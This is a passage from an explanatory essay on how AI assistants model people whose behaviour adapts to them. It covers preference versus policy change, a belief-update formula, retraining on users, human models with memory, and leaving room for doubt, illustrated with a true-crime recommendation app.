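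The appendix's result is about changing preferences, not changing policies. A listener who used to like jazz and now prefers punk has a new preference, while one who still likes jazz but has stopped clicking on it has only a new policy. In the paper's successful methods, the person's policy changes repeatedly while their preferences follow a preset sequence. The result therefore doesn't prove that assistance fails when people adapt their behavior.

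The proof also doesn't show that assistance fails whenever a person's tastes respond to what the assistant does. It assumes that the person switches to whichever taste the assistant is least able to recognize. Someone who tires of comedies after watching fifty is responding to what they have already seen, but they don't choose their new taste that way. The proof also assumes that the person has fewer possible actions than possible preferences. This is rarely true of people who can describe what they want in words, though it is often true of people using a like button.

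### When the assumption is safe

Designers can usually treat a person's policy as fixed if the person has little time or reason to change it. This is true of a stranger who uses a delivery robot once, and roughly true of the Minecraft players, who shared the assistant's goal and had one building session with it. Treating the policy as fixed is also safe when the assistant changes only the task, or when people change their behavior but don't start to look like people with different goals, as with the fans who click 60 percent of the time, whom the app still recognizes.

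In other cases the assistant draws roughly the right conclusions but helps less than it could. It may take more evidence than necessary to reach them, as the app does with those fans. It may also miss what people could do with a better partner, as a robot that interprets actions literally can when someone is trying to teach it. These losses are easy to overlook because nothing visibly goes wrong.

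The serious failures happen when a person's new behavior matches what the model predicts for a different kind of person. The fans who hide their interest in true crime look like people who dislike it, and the viewer who skipped good comedies looked like someone who only wanted horror. Incentives make this more likely, because people who expect the system to use the truth against them will try to resemble whoever gets better treatment.

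An assistant can also become confidently wrong about someone who is trying to correct it. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac give a general formula for the literal robot that would not build the shape its partner wanted. Suppose the person's goal has k equally good next acts, and each of them is also among the m equally good next acts for a rival goal. If the robot starts with probability b for the true goal, then after one of those acts its belief can rise no higher than

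m × b / (m × b + k × (1 − b))

When k = m, this equals b, and the robot learns nothing. If b is 20 percent, the robot is still 80 percent sure of the wrong goal after seeing the person do exactly the right thing.

### Retraining on people who have the assistant

The most direct fix is to collect data from people while they use the assistant and refit the human model. This can correct errors caused by either unfamiliar situations or changed policies, so a designer doesn't need to know which caused them.

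But the designer needs to know what those people wanted. The Minecraft researchers knew because they had handed out the blueprints. The designer of the true-crime app has only clicks. If the designer retrained the app on its own conclusions, it would count most hiding fans as non-fans. This would wrongly raise its estimate of how often non-fans click from 20 percent toward 30. To avoid this, the designer would need to learn some users' tastes from another source, such as a survey.

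Retraining also has to continue, because each new assistant may change people's behavior again. The process may settle on a bad outcome, as it did for the cursor machine that kept measuring people's reactions.

### Models of people who remember and adapt

Another fix is to give the human model a memory of what has happened so far. When Laidlaw and colleagues removed the memory from their best imitation model, its error rose from 1.89 to 2.13 on solo play and from 1.99 to 2.12 on assisted play. Memory helped more when no assistant was present, so most of the benefit probably didn't come from capturing how people respond to a helper. The researchers suggest that memory also lets a model infer what kind of player it is imitating, such as an expert or a beginner.

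Planning is harder for the assistant when the person remembers and learns from what they see. *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later*, a researcher's account of an early project on helping people who are still learning, explains why. In the basic assistance game, only the person's goal is hidden. If the person is also learning, the assistant must also track the beliefs they have formed from what they have seen, which are a far larger unknown.

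Even so, the AI's task can be treated as a planning problem for a single agent. Çelikok, Oliehoek and Kaski model the human as someone who holds beliefs about the AI, updates them by Bayes' rule and chooses the best response. They show that the AI's task is still a POMDP in which the planner also learns how its surroundings react. Their experiments used simulated people. Like nested training, the approach assumes a fixed rule for how people adapt, so it can still go wrong if they adapt differently.

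Language models might provide richer models of how people react. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training chatbots in an assistance game with a language model that plays a person with a task. But if the simulated people were as overly strategic as the digital twins of Netflix users, the assistant might learn to infer hidden motives from ordinary requests.

### Leaving room for doubt

The simplest repair is to allow a small chance that the model is wrong, which is enough for later evidence to correct the estimate. Suppose the true-crime app assumes a 10 percent chance that any given fan is hiding and clicks only 40 percent of the time. After five skips in a row, the estimated probability that the person is a fan is 2.4 percent, compared with 0.1 percent under the old model. After 20 videos with eight clicks, the estimate is 45 percent, compared with 0.4 percent under the old model. After 50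 videos with 20 clicks, it reaches 95 percent.

Fans who behave as before lose almost nothing, since the app recognizes them nearly as fast. People who aren't fans do worse. After 20 videos and four clicks, the old model gives almost no chance that they are fans, while the model that allows for hiding still gives a 1.6 percent chance that they are fans hiding their interest. If missing a fan counts as a serious mistake, the app will show them a few more murder videos than they want.

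A designer can also allow for behavior that fits no goal. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac note that a robot watching someone place a block far from the structure would typically lose confidence and choose not to act. This safeguard doesn't help when misleading behavior looks ordinary. If fans hiding their interest in true crime clicked on exactly 20 percent of true-crime videos, their clicks would look the same as everyone else's, so no model could identify them from their clicks.
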